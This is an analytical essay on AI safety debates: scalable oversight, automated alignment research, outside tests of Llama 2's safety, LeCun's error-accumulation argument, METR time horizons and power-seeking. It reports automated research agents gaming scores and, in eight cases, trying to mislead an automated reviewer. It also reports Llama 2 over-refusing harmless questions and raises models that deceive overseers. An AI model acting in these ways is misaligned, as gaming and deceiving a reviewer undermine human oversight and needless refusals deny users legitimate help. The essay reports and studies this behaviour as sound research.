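
*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how well such help would work as the gap in ability grows. The study treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system and rated both on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage can expect to take about ten points in every eleven. Engels calculated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap if trusted models checked a somewhat stronger one, which then became trusted and helped to check the next. The rate was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5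 per cent for Mafia (a party game in which some players hide which side they are on), 10.0 per cent for finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4 per cent for a war game. These rates fell further when the supervised systems were stronger.

These games are simplified, and the exact figures would probably not apply to real research. But the handovers in the calculation closely resemble OpenAI's plan, and even in the best of the four games they failed almost half the time.

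*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute, raised a different difficulty. The paper reports no experiments. It argues that even if developers built automated researchers and none of these secretly worked against them, much of the research would still consist of tasks that have no clear test of success and that people tend to judge badly. One example is deciding whether good results in a laboratory mean that a system will be safe outside it. Human approval is a poor guide to correctness on such tasks, so training for approval would produce the kinds of mistakes that people overlook.

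Combining the evidence is one of these tasks. Suppose five safety tests each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a fault. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. If they share a blind spot because the same AI model designed all of them, the chance could be as high as one in ten. Someone who wrongly assumed the tests were independent could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of up to 10,000, even if they assessed each test accurately.

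LeCun would presumably answer that engineers find such mistakes as they go along. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science normally works this way, but doubt it can here. If the mistake is to declare a dangerous system safe, people may discover it only after releasing the system. The Comet crashes support the same objection to the comparison with turbojets.

### Automated researchers in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had built something close to the automated researcher that OpenAI had proposed, at least for narrow problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem that Burns and colleagues had studied, with two small open-weights models as supervisor and student. The student again had to learn which chatbot answers people preferred.

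Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The Claude agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings with one another, and recovered 97 per cent after five days. Their work cost about $18,000. On this kind of task, OpenAI's student models had usually recovered about a tenth of the gap, although the models and data were different.

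Two findings weaken this result. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, it produced no statistically significant improvement, though they suspected that they had adapted it badly. The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. For instance, the most common answer to a mathematical question was often right, so they did not need the weak supervisor.

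A more basic limitation is that the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back scores that the researchers calculated from the correct answers. Such scores won't be available for work that no person can check, because nobody will have the correct answers.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents to directly correct ten faults that other researchers had already learned to measure, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising training methods for a small model. Each method got about half an hour of training on a single processor, and the researchers rejected any that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

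The best-scoring method for each fault also reduced it on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times the size of the original. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores but the researchers could not, and Chen and colleagues advise against reading the results as a direct comparison.

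They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved methods. None of the reported results came from these 39 attempts, but the researchers warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

The last of their experiments came closest to testing the supervision argument. Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released version, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. The best-scoring training set contained about 2,400 examples,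 whereas Llama 2's developers had collected over 1.4 million human comparisons. Those figures aren't quite comparable, because the early version had already had some relevant training and the audit covered only ten faults.

So a weaker model can help align a stronger one when the gap between them is small and somebody has already worked out how to measure the faults. That is encouraging both for OpenAI's remedy and for the view that safety comes from testing and correcting, which is what the agents were doing. But Chen and colleagues chose these faults because benchmarks, rather than people's open-ended judgement, could show whether a correction had worked. They say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, the kind that worried OpenAI.

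### What result would settle the question

A decisive experiment would have to keep the correct answers from everyone who trains the model or adjusts the method. Burns and colleagues partly met this standard by setting aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end, but they checked their student models against the correct answers many times while developing their methods.

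A fuller version could use people as the supervisors. Non-specialists, with whatever AI help they wanted, would train a model on problems in medicine, law or engineering that they could not solve or check themselves. Specialists with plenty of time would then judge the model's work on new problems. The researchers would repeat this while widening the gap in ability between the supervisors and the model. They would also include some models deliberately trained to deceive, because a method that works only on cooperative models would not address OpenAI's worry about models that undermine their own supervision.

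If the models kept doing what the specialists would have wanted as the gap in ability widened, the supervision argument would lose most of its force, even if people could not follow the work. If the results got steadily worse, OpenAI would have been right about the method in the experiment. Plain RLHF could fail while debate or some other form of assistance succeeded, so each method would need its own trial. The evidence so far is mixed. In OpenAI's study, stronger students recovered a larger share of the performance gap on the language tasks but a smaller share on the chess puzzles.

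Even a long run of good results would not directly test OpenAI's claim, because the specialists can mark the model's work only while some person is still able to, and the claim is about systems beyond that point. Developers would have to decide whether a trend that had held across every gap in ability they could measure would continue across one they could not. Bowkis and colleagues count that among the judgements that people are likely to get wrong.

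## What outside tests found about Llama 2's safety training

Touvron and colleagues tested Llama 2's safety with Meta's own prompts, raters and content standards. Because Meta had published the weights, outside researchers could test the chat models on other prompts. Within months, they confirmed that Llama 2 rarely complied with blunt harmful requests in English, but they also found that it refused many harmless questions and did worse in other languages.

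### Blunt requests in English

In *Do-Not-Answer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 939 questions that a responsible chatbot should refuse, challenge or answer only with a warning. They put the questions to six models, and three annotators judged the answers. The smallest Llama 2 chat model gave three harmful answers, fewer than ChatGPT (14), Claude (16) or GPT-4 (23). The worst of the six, the Chinese open model ChatGLM2, gave 85. Llama 2's three failures all came when users treated the chatbot as a human companion and it replied as one, which the researchers thought might lead people to depend on it.

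*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) tested models with 100 short prompts about subjects such as fraud, weapons and self-harm. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave no unsafe answers, and GPT-4 gave one. The open model Mistral 7B answered unsafely 49 per cent of the time, and several other open models did worse.

These results support Meta's claim that Llama 2 broke safety guidelines about as rarely as rival chatbots or more rarely, but both tests contained only requests that a model should not simply carry out. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledged that a model that refused everything would have beaten all six models they tested. Their questions were also fairly easy, and some of these researchers later wrote that the six models had readily rejected about 90 per cent of them.

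### Harmless questions that look dangerous

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested for false refusals with 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill weeds or how to steal a car in a video game. They made small changes to produce 200 harmful counterparts, for example by turning a question about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) into one about killing a person. People read every answer and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Partial refusals included answers that lectured the user about killing before suggesting ways to kill time at an airport.

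The researchers tested the largest Llama 2 chat model with and without Meta's original system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's first message. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models (2024)* reproduces the prompt's opening instructions to be as helpful as possible "while being safe" and to avoid many kinds of harmful content.

| Model | Harmless questions refused, fully + partly | Harmful questions refused, fully + partly | Gap between full refusals |
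|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with Meta's system prompt | 38% + 21.6% | 99.5% + 0.5% | 61.5 points |
| Llama 2 without it | 14% + 15.6% | 97.5% + 2.5% | 83.5 points |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% + 2% | 97.5% + 2% | 91.1 points |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% + 9.2% | 87.5% + 9% | 77.9 points |
| Mistral 7B without one | 0.8% + 0.8% | 23.5% + 12.5% | 22.7 points |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows how well each model distinguished harmful questions from harmless ones. A model that refused everything or answered everything would score zero. Llama 2 with its system prompt refused more of the harmful questions than any other model in the table, but GPT-4 refused nearly as many of them and far fewer of the harmless ones.

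When asked where to buy a can of coke, Llama 2 with the system prompt replied that the question contained "a harmful and illegal request" and declined to help anyone obtain drugs. It also fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that used violent or criminal language in a plainly safe setting, such as a video game.

Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models had probably learned to react to certain words instead of to the whole question. If most of the training examples that mentioned killing were dangerous requests, a model could do well in training by refusing whenever the word appeared. It could also do well on a safety test made up of dangerous requests, where alarming words and bad intentions nearly always appear together. The fault shows only when a test includes one without the other. The researchers could not check this explanation against Llama 2's training data, which Meta had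 not published.

The explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. When a user asked how to kill a person in Call of Duty, the model's refusal mentioned video games, so it had recognized the context and still refused. Without the system prompt, the model would explain how to build a weapon in Minecraft but would not help a user beat a partner at checkers.

The researchers had chosen every question to look dangerous, so Llama 2 would have refused less than 38 per cent of ordinary questions. But even a low rate of false refusals can matter, because most people's questions are harmless. Suppose one question in a thousand is harmful, and a chatbot refuses all of those and 1 per cent of the rest. About ten in every eleven refusals would then be of harmless questions. Röttger and colleagues thought some false refusals could still be acceptable for the sake of safety, since a refusal does not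 obviously hurt anyone.

### Other languages and longer conversations

Touvron and colleagues had tested Llama 2's safety only in English, which made up about 90 per cent of its training text. In *All Languages Matter* (2023), Wang, Tu and colleagues used translations to test four models on the same 2,800 prompts in ten languages. ChatGPT, which graded the answers, rated 14.6 per cent of Llama 2's English answers unsafe, the highest English figure of the four models. Across the seven other languages that Llama 2 supported, the average was 23.6 per cent.

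Two people then checked samples of the answers from ChatGPT and Llama 2. They judged 16.0 per cent of Llama 2's answers unsafe in English, 40.3 per cent in Chinese and 40.7 per cent in Hindi. For ChatGPT, the figures were 2.3, 5.8 and 9.3 per cent.

The English result is hard to reconcile with the almost perfect scores in the earlier tests, but the prompts probably explain much of the difference. Some told the model to ignore a question and repeat a false statement, such as that junk food is healthy, and others asked it to play an unpleasant character. Prompts like these contain few of the alarming words that a model may have learned to react to.

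A second Chinese test had very different results. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards in Large Language Models*, put 3,042 questions, about a third of them harmless, to five models. Llama 2 came last with 128 harmful answers, against 46 for the best model, Alibaba's Qwen. But 113 of the 128 were about politics, history and other subjects sensitive in China. The researchers had GPT-4 judge answers on those subjects from the official Chinese position, considering, among other things, whether an answer might disturb social stability. One of the questions was about the "Tank Man" photograph of 1989, so an accurate answer could have counted as harmful.

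On the remaining 2,700 or so questions, Llama 2 gave only 15 harmful answers, roughly half of 1 per cent and the fewest of the five. The human check by Wang, Tu and colleagues had found 40 per cent for Chinese. The two teams used different prompts and different judges, and GPT-4 may have missed some failures. When people checked its judgements on another model's answers, it did no better than guessing on the harmful ones. A percentage from a safety test therefore means little unless the reader knows who wrote the prompts and who marked the answers. Comparisons between models within each test are more informative.

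Most of these tests used single questions, although people usually talk to a chatbot for longer. In *Benchmarking Llama2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT for Factuality, Toxicity, Bias* (2024), Nadeau, Kroutikov and colleagues compared small open models on business tasks, using OpenAI's GPT as the standard. Llama 2 did well on factual accuracy and on avoiding toxic language, but it was the most likely to make things up. The open models became significantly less safe in conversations of several turns, and only Mistral still performed well.

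### What Meta changed

Meta stopped recommending the system prompt after complaints, including criticism from Röttger and colleagues in an early version of their paper. The table shows that without the prompt, full refusals of harmless questions fell from 38 to 14 per cent, and the model still never fully complied with a harmful one. It refused five harmful questions only in part, up from one.

Deleting the one-paragraph system prompt brought a large improvement, but the model remained sensitive to certain words. It still fully refused 15 of the 25 questions with a plainly safe setting.

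In December 2023 Meta launched Purple Llama, a collection of tools for testing and protecting applications built on open models. One of them, Llama Guard, is a separate language model that classifies a user's message or a chatbot's answer as safe or unsafe. An application can then withhold an unsafe answer that the chatbot's own training failed to prevent. Engineers often add a second part in this way to catch the failures of one they cannot make perfectly reliable.

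Vidgen and colleagues tested Llama Guard and four other filters on 3,000 chatbot answers that people had already labelled. Llama Guard was more consistent than most of the others, but on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders it passed all the safe answers and caught only 1 per cent of the unsafe ones. Vidgen and colleagues suggested that a different threshold for calling an answer unsafe might help.

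Meta soon released a second version, Llama Guard 2. *WalledEval* (2024), a toolkit for safety testing, uses it to judge other models' answers because it outperformed the alternatives tested. That is a good sign for the filter in general, but it doesn't show whether Meta had closed the gap on self-harm.

Meta also worked on false refusals. *OR-Bench* (2024) reports that by then researchers at Meta, OpenAI and Google defined a false refusal in much the same way, as refusing to help when a safe and plausible answer is possible. Meta said that Llama 3, released in April 2024, was much less likely than Llama 2 to refuse harmless questions. A year later it said that Llama 4 refused less often on debated political and social topics. Both claims rest on Meta's own measurements, and the Llama 4 claim concerns a different problem from refusing the question about a can of coke.

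Developers were also still working on the opposite fault, compliance with disguised harmful requests. It was one of the ten faults that Chen and colleagues gave their automated researchers in 2026. The agents found a training method that reduced it in a small model, including on a test they had not seen.

### Safety training on a model that anyone can change

Researchers also found that later training could undo the safety training of openly released models, as Wang, Zhai and colleagues noted in reviewing earlier work. This matters more when the weights are public, because a company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it, refuse to retrain it for some purposes and withdraw a faulty version. Meta could do none of this with downloaded copies of Llama 2, which would keep working unchanged even if the company improved the next model.

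Filters such as Llama Guard have the same weakness, because someone who runs a private copy of the model in order to misuse it will leave the filter out. A business that runs a public chatbot still has good reason to use one to protect its customers.

Such a person could also start with the base version of Llama 2, which Meta released alongside the chat model. The base version had learned to predict text but had not gone through the further training that taught the chat model to decline harmful requests or handle them safely. Touvron and colleagues advised developers to test and tune the chat models for their own applications before releasing them, but that advice helps only if the developer wants a safe product.

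Llama 2's safety training therefore made accidents and casual misuse less likely but did little to stop a determined person. If the model was as weak as Clegg said, such a person could not have done much harm with it anyway. In that case, the protection came from the model's weakness and would shrink as Meta released more capable models.

### Which kind of safety improved

The history of the system prompt is close to what LeCun meant by refinement. Outside testers found a fault, Meta made a change, and the same test showed that the change had helped. This was easier because Meta had published the weights, so the researchers did not need its permission to run the model. This history supports the claim that developers can make a chatbot's everyday behaviour safer through repeated testing and correction.

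The faults were easy to detect, though. They were common enough to show up in a few hundred questions, and people could see what had gone wrong. In XSTest, two annotators agreed on about 96 per cent of Llama 2's answers. The faults could also be harmless, as when a person could not get help finding a can of coke.

OpenAI's supervision argument is about work that people cannot judge so easily, and none of these tests included such work. They also didn't check whether a model behaves well only while people are testing it. The improvements to Llama 2 are therefore good evidence about chatbots with visible faults, but they give little reason to expect the same process to work on a system whose mistakes people cannot recognise or whose first serious failure they cannot reverse.

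## Whether language models were on the path to superintelligence

The outside tests of Llama 2 provide some evidence about LLMs, but their relevance to superintelligence depends on whether improving LLMs can produce it. If it can, researchers already had a design to study in 2023, and LeCun's comparison with turbojets fails. If not, much of the work on making chatbots safe may not apply to superintelligence.

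Some of that work would carry over in either case. In a 2024 interview, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that the reward model in RLHF was very similar to the objective his own proposed systems would use for planning. He thought using the reward model for planning would be more efficient than using it for fine-tuning. So if people reward convincing mistakes, as the judges did in the experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, his systems could have the same problem.

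### What LeCun thought was missing

LeCun told Fridman that intelligent behaviour requires an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. He said LLMs had none of these, or had them only in a very primitive form, though he thought they were useful products.

He blamed this partly on learning from text. An LLM's training text came to about 20 trillion bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes alone. Children learn from what they see that unsupported objects fall and that hidden ones still exist, mostly before they can talk.

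The comparison measures how much data a child receives, which is a poor guide to how much the child learns. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives about 70 billion bytes by this estimate and learns almost nothing from them. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* also mentions a lower estimate of what the optic nerve can carry, which would cut the child's advantage from 50 times to about five. People blind from birth also learn to reason and plan, though LeCun could answer that touch supplies a similar amount of data.

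LeCun also objected to how LLMs reason. An LLM does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it uses no more computation on a hard question than on an easy one with an answer of the same length, whereas people think for longer when a problem is harder. He expected that within a few years many systems would plan their answers before giving them, but he thought their design would be extremely different from that of an LLM.

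LeCun was right that such systems would come, but developers built them from LLMs, by training the models to write out long working before they answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of working does about a hundred times as much computation as one that writes 100, so a model can do more computation on a harder problem by writing more. The limit LeCun described applied to each token but not to the whole answer.

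### The formula for accumulating errors

LeCun also had a mathematical argument, which LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for the Harvard talk, set out in a few lines. LLMs are autoregressive, meaning that they produce one token at a time and use each token in choosing the next. Let *e* be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then:

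P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

| Chance of error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun concluded that autoregressive LLMs were "doomed" and that nobody could fix the problem without a major redesign. But the table also supports a more hopeful reading, because cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model write ten times as much with the same reliability. Under the formula, the limit on length depends on how low training can push *e*.

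He told Fridman that the formula assumes errors are independent, which he called "a very strong assumption". But independence matters less than how the error rate changes over the course of an answer. Let *e*ᵢ be the chance that token *i* is wrong, given that every token before it was right. The chance of an answer with no wrong tokens is exactly (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)…(1 − *e*ₙ), whether or not errors are independent. This chance falls exponentially with the length of the answer if *e*ᵢ stays above some fixed level greater than zero. If *e*ᵢ instead started at 1 per cent and fell in proportion to 1/*i*, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct about 93 per cent of the time.

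Some evidence suggests that the error rate varies greatly between tokens. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite earlier measurements in which only about 9 per cent of tokens depended strongly on distant text. The rest are mostly easy to predict from nearby words. If only those 9 per cent could go wrong, each with a 1 per cent chance, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about 40 per cent of the time. But at 10,000 tokens the figure would be about 0.01 per cent, so unevenness only delays the decline. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer, but they did not measure whether it does.

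The weakest assumption is that a single wrong token ruins the answer. A model may write that 7 × 8 is 54, correct this to 56 two lines later, and finish with the right result. Suppose each token has a 1 per cent chance of taking a correct answer off course, and each token written while the answer is off course has a 10 per cent chance of bringing it back. The chance that the answer is on course then settles at about 91 per cent, however long it gets.

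Some mistakes cannot be repaired this way, such as deleting the only copy of a file. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still treats early errors as the main structural weakness of these models, because a model cannot take back a token it has produced. A participant in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* defended a version of LeCun's argument that does not assume a constant error rate. The longer a model writes, the further its text can drift from the human writing it learned from, and it may never have learned to recover from its own kinds of mistakes. If so, errors should become more frequent as the answer goes on.

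### Tests with models that work before answering

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. A model was given a list of common words, each with a number, and then one word per turn. It had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer directly, even the best model in this part of the study, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. The error rate rose as the task went on, which is worse than LeCun's formula assumes. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the more new ones the model made, and making the models larger did not fix the problem.

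The researchers then tested versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering. On the hundredth turn, these models were about as accurate when all the earlier answers in the record were wrong as when all of them were right.

In another test, Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of numbers that models could add up in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written working, even very large models failed beyond about six numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had been trained to write out its working, managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result implies an error rate of only about one in 10,000 steps.

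So LeCun had identified a real fault in plain LLMs, but he was wrong that fixing it would take a major redesign, at least for this task, since the newer models still produce one token at a time. However, these models may have ignored their earlier mistakes without recognising them, because their written working did not refer back to previous answers. That strategy would fail in a long project where each stage builds on the last. Sinha and colleagues also caution that success on such an artificial task is necessary but not sufficient for success on real ones.

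In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a program outside the model to deal with the model's errors. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. The program asked an LLM for one move at a time, threw out answers that showed signs of confusion, and kept asking until one move was a set number of votes ahead of every other.

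Voting can make errors rare enough for this to work. Suppose a model chooses the right move 99 per cent of the time and the same wrong move the other 1 per cent. If the program accepts a move only when it leads by four votes, it will accept the wrong one about once in 100 million decisions, which gives it about a 99 per cent chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. This assumes that the votes are independent. If a model makes the same mistake nearly every time, the mistake will win the vote.

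Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without error, using relatively small models that had no special training in reasoning. But they decided in advance how to divide the task into steps, and ordinary software kept the process in order. Most research projects do not come already divided into a million small steps. The experiment is good evidence that unreliable parts can make a reliable system, which engineers in other fields already knew, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an LLM can plan.

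### LeCun's forecasts and his doubts about safety training

In June 2023, LeCun predicted that within a few years developers would almost completely abandon LLMs for better algorithms, Kahn reported. More than three years later, they had not. When LeCun left Meta in November 2025, he complained that the leading companies were focusing exclusively on LLMs. His other main forecast, made in 2024, was that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer, so it is too early to judge.

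His view that LLMs could not be made reliably controllable is harder to assess. On his Harvard slides he wrote that they "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." He told Fridman that fine-tuning might cover 80 per cent of the questions people ask, but that the rest are so numerous that someone can always find a prompt unlike anything in the training data. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he made the same claims in September 2025, while he was still Meta's chief AI scientist.

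LeCun's view was much more pessimistic than that of the Llama 2 paper, which reported that safety training had made harmful answers rare and treated the remaining failures as work still to do. LeCun thought that some failures would always remain. The outside tests fit both views, since Llama 2 handled blunt requests in English well and trickier prompts in other languages much worse. The two sides also used different standards. A company can sell a chatbot that fails once in a thousand conversations, but that rate would be alarming in a system that controlled something dangerous.

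### METR's time horizons

LeCun's remarks about planning and accumulating errors suggest that LLMs should do badly on long tasks. METR, an American research organisation, measures how AI agents (models that can use a computer) perform on tasks of different lengths. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same tasks. It then estimates each agent's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

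| Model | Release | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which predates a March correction that lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But the increase since GPT-4 is more than 250-fold, far too large for these problems to account for.

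An agent with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, and useful work often needs a much higher success rate, so the figure does not mean that the agent can replace a person for two working days. Ord (2025) notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon fell from 59 minutes to 15 when METR required 80 per cent success rather than 50. METR's tasks also had answers that a computer could mark, put few limits on resources and involved no other agents. Ord points out that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can mark the answers, so agents may do worse in an ordinary office.

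Ord found that a simple rule fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve did. The rule assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would take to do the task. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Under this rule, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, and an agent that completes half of 16-hour tasks would reach 99 per cent reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less.

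If the rule holds, LeCun was roughly right about the shape of the decline but wrong to think it doomed LLMs, because developers kept reducing the failure rate. People seemed to do better on long tasks than the rule predicts. Their success rate was about 50 per cent at an hour and a half and above 20 per cent at 12 hours, where the rule gives about 6 per cent. This may be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes, though Ord notes that combining results from people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

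Ord later changed his mind about AI agents as well, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that their failure rates probably fall during a task. That would count against the idea that errors lead to more errors. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that METR's curves cannot show that failure rates fall. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each kind of task, but the rate is higher for some kinds than for others. Its successes on long tasks will come mostly from the kinds with low failure rates, so it will seem to become more reliable during a task.

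Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations, because they show whether an agent succeeds half the time on every task or always on half of them. Zhao examined METR's repeated runs and found that the results for five leading models in the older data counted against a falling failure rate, under assumptions the data could not confirm. In the newer data, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. So the horizons are strong evidence that LLM-based agents can complete much longer tasks than before, but they don't settle whether mistakes still accumulate within a task.

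### Hard benchmarks and the software around a model

LeCun's 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and the use of tools among the things LLMs were not good for. On mathematics, at least, this is out of date. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship, scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

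ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what LeCun meant by planning. It puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve, where it must work out what to do. The best score at its release in March 2026 was about 0.5 per cent. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation added that it was not claiming Astra had reached human-level general intelligence.

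The gap between Astra's two scores shows why the definition of an LLM matters. LeCun's formula describes a network that was trained to predict text and that answers immediately. By 2026, developers were also training models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful work, and giving them calculators, search engines, files for notes, and programs that run several attempts and compare them. Notes in a file are a crude form of lasting memory, and a program that compares attempts does some of the searching that LeCun wanted a planner to do.

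LeCun may well be right if he meant only that a bare text predictor would not become superintelligent, but few of the people he disagreed with expected one to. If he meant that no system with an LLM at its centre could become superintelligent, the results since 2023 are evidence against his claim but do not refute it. They come mainly from work done on a computer, often with clear measures of success, and provide little evidence about physical tasks such as the one he liked to mention, in which a ten-year-old learns to clear a dinner table and fill a dishwasher in one attempt.

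### AMI Labs and what would settle the dispute

After leaving Meta, LeCun co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris in December 2025. He became executive chairman, with Alexandre LeBrun as chief executive. The name comes from his time at Meta, when he explained in a talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that his colleagues pronounced the initials "ami", French for "friend". In March 2026 the company announced that it had raised $1.03 billion in its first big funding round, from investors including Bezos Expeditions, Nvidia and Samsung.

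AMI Labs is trying to build systems that can remember, plan and understand the physical world, abilities LeCun thought LLMs lacked. Their central component would be a world model, which predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a particular action. LeCun's models learn to predict a simplified description rather than every detail, because some details are unpredictable, such as the exact texture of a carpet that comes into view when a camera turns. The company hopes to develop these models with partners in manufacturing, robotics and medicine, and does not expect to have a product to sell for about five years.

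LeCun has not softened his view. In September 2026 he called LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. His departure from Meta shows that he meant what he said there, and investors' funding shows that some of them think he could be right, but neither is evidence that world models will work better.

The strongest evidence against him would be an LLM-based system that could learn an unfamiliar job about as quickly as a person, remember it for months and finish long projects that no computer could grade. The evidence would be even stronger if the system could also learn physical work. He would look right if LLM-based systems stopped improving on such tasks despite much more computing power and training, while systems built around world models overtook them.

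A superintelligent machine could combine an LLM with a world model, and both sides would then claim to have been right. In that case, too, the LLM part of the design already existed in 2023.

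## Whether a machine must be given a wish for power

In his Harvard slides, LeCun predicted that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence in every domain, and he thought people should welcome this. He was calm about it because he considered intelligence separate from the wish for power. He thought a machine would have that wish only if somebody built it in, and that nobody would be stupid enough to do so.

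### Horns, elephants and orangutans

In Paris in June 2023, LeCun called the idea of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines", as Taylor reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023). He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had made the argument in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They argued that people tend to assume intelligence and dominance go together because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and reproduce. But intelligence does not itself create a drive to dominate, they wrote, any more than horns do. That drive came separately from natural selection, which AI systems never went through.

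Zador and LeCun supported this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

These examples show that a clever animal need not want to rule others, but not that it is safe to live beside a cleverer one. In *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, Perrigo recounts that when LeCun brought up orangutans in his TIME interview, the interviewer answered that this was why humans were the dominant species and orangutans were not. People have endangered orangutans largely by clearing their forests for timber and farmland, and hardly anyone did so out of a wish to rule them. Tegmark made the same point to Griffiths about species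 that people wiped out as a by-product of making money.

The argument also assumes that AI systems will not evolve. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) points out that natural selection favours whatever best evades attempts to destroy it, as with antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and that the debate about AI largely overlooks this. For now developers choose which models to copy, much as breeders choose dogs, and breeding made dogs friendlier than wolves. But a developer who discards every model that fails a safety test keeps any whose faults the test missed. Biologists and AI scholars have since warned about "evolvable AI" in a scientific journal, and Boudry disputes their warning in *What Does AI Want?*.

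### A robot that fetches coffee

The main reply to LeCun is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. It does not depend on evolution or require a machine to feel fear or ambition. The machine would only need to choose actions by how well they serve its goal.

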